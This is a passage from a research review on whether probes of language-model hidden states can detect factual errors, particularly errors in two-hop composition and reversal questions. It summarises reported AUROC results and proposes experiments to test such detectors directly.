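Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, found a similar division. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. The model's own states were consistently better predictors on factual questions but no better in mathematics. Where they are no better, the probe may be detecting only that the question is hard. Two-hop questions combine recall with a reasoning step, so either result is plausible for them.

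### Recall or truth?

Cheang, Chan and colleagues make the sceptical case in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether the result is true. For example, a model may correctly complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", then wrongly give the same answer for "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Both answers draw on the strong association between Obama and Chicago.

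They separated such errors from blind guesses by blocking attention to the subject and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. They classified an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors on 12,293 prompts. They then tested how well different signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers.

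| Signal (AUROC, Llama 3 8B) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe of attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe of the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |

Composition errors probably resemble associated errors. A model that gives "John Lennon" as the spouse of the performer of *Imagine* has recalled a real fact about the song, and a model that names Mozart's own wife has recalled a real fact about Mozart. A detector would therefore probably score closer to 0.69 than to 0.93. A probe might still be worth using, because the answer's probability was no better than chance at detecting associated errors.

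A failed reversal about an obscure person should look more like an unassociated error. The model recalls little from the name "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", and a probe might well detect that. If the question starts from something better known, such as a famous venue, the model may instead recall a wrong band that is strongly associated with it. These are extrapolations, since Cheang and colleagues tested only single facts and did not separate facts a model knows in only one direction from facts it doesn't know.

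Hadas Orgad and colleagues, however, found that a model's hidden states can encode the correct answer while the model gives a wrong one. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Orgad's team also found that their probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual recall, but not between very different ones. A probe trained on one-hop questions might therefore fail on two-hop questions even if the hidden states contain the answer.

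Zorik Gekhman and colleagues scored possible answers using either a model's output probabilities or its internal computations. In three open models, the internal scores revealed more factual knowledge than the output probabilities did, by an average relative gap of 40 percent. In some cases, the internal scores ranked the answers perfectly, but the model never produced the right one in 1,000 attempts.

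Because this method supplies candidate answers, the model can work backward from them. Once "Yoko Ono" follows the question, the model can recall Lennon from her name and compare him with the performer of *Imagine*. Given "Tom Cruise", it can likewise recall his mother, as it can in multiple-choice reversal questions. High internal scores for these names would show that the weights contain the necessary facts, but not that the hidden state contained the answer before the candidate was supplied. Scoring candidates could therefore detect reversal errors that a probe of the question alone cannot, if the right name is on the list.

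The two sides are compatible because a model can rank the right answer first among several candidates even when a single threshold fails to separate right from wrong answers across many questions.

In a newer paper, *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) try to remove misleading cues from such tests. They add "True" or "False" after the model's answer and train a probe to detect whether the added word is accurate. Both words follow right and wrong answers equally often, so answer length alone can't predict the label. Nonlinear probes trained on one trivia dataset reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76 on that dataset and 0.57 to 0.74 on two others. But shortcuts are still possible, because if correct answers tend to be short, a nonlinear probe can learn that "True" is usually accurate after short answers and "False" after long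 ones. It could use strength of recall in the same way, so the results don't refute Cheang and colleagues.

### Evidence from written reasoning

Hidden states from a written chain of thought can contain information that is missing when the model answers immediately. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied these states one at a time into a run in which the model had to answer directly. The right answer resulted from 17 percent of the states in Llama 3.1 8B and 28 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. A linear probe could predict which states would work, with a mean AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen.

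They also built a direction for each question from the states that gave the right answer and those that didn't. Turning the direct run's last hidden state toward it raised Llama's accuracy from 46 to 85 percent. However, building the direction requires knowing which states gave the right answer, and an average direction for a whole task brought no improvement. The experiment shows that the upper layers can often reach the answer from a suitable state, but not that the direct run had already found the answer.

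Confidence in a later step can also hide an error in an earlier one. In *LoRU*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B two-step chains in which the first answer was correct, wrong but similar, or wrong and dissimilar. In 64 percent of 1,042 chains, the model was more confident in its second answer with the first step present than without it. There was no reliable difference between correct first answers and wrong, dissimilar ones. If silent reasoning works the same way, a model that retrieves the wrong performer could still be confident about that person's spouse.

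### The experiment nobody seems to have run

As of early December 2026, no published detector appears to have been tested specifically on reversal errors, or on composition errors where the model knows the individual facts. Some detectors have results on multi-hop questions in general. *LoRU* includes 458 four-hop questions, but it scores uncertainty in the written reasoning. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of false answers, includes HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more than one document. On Qwen3-8B, a detector called PRISM had an AUROC of 0.88 on ordinary trivia and 0.66 on HotpotQA. SelfCheck-BERT, which compares several sampled answers, did better on HotpotQA (0.73) than on trivia (0.64). These scores mix errors from missing facts with errors in combining known facts.

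A direct test for composition would use two-hop questions that the model can't answer by a shortcut and whose individual facts pass the stricter check of Yu and colleagues, which requires correct answers under several paraphrases. Researchers would record the hidden states before the first answer token and train separate probes to read the bridge entity, read the answer, and predict failure.

The probe should be tested on new subjects and new bridge entities, with comparisons made within one type of question, such as a person's age at death followed by the element with that number. If types were mixed, the probe could score well by learning which ones are hard. It would also have to outperform a detector trained on the model's output probabilities with the same labels, and a probe trained on another model's hidden states. Liu and colleagues' 1,029 two-hop questions for Llama would be enough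 for a first attempt. With 420 wrong and 609 right answers, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.02, although splitting the questions by type would increase it.

Testing reversal requires invented facts, because the experimenters must know which directions the model has seen. They could train a model on some couples in one order only ("A is married to B") and on others in both orders, then ask whom B is married to. A probe would have to tell, for couples left out of its own training, whether the model has learned the direction the question needs. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs that models store the two directions separately, so detecting the forward fact would not be enough. Each second-named spouse should also appear first in unrelated facts; otherwise, the probe could succeed just by recognising names that never began a training sentence.
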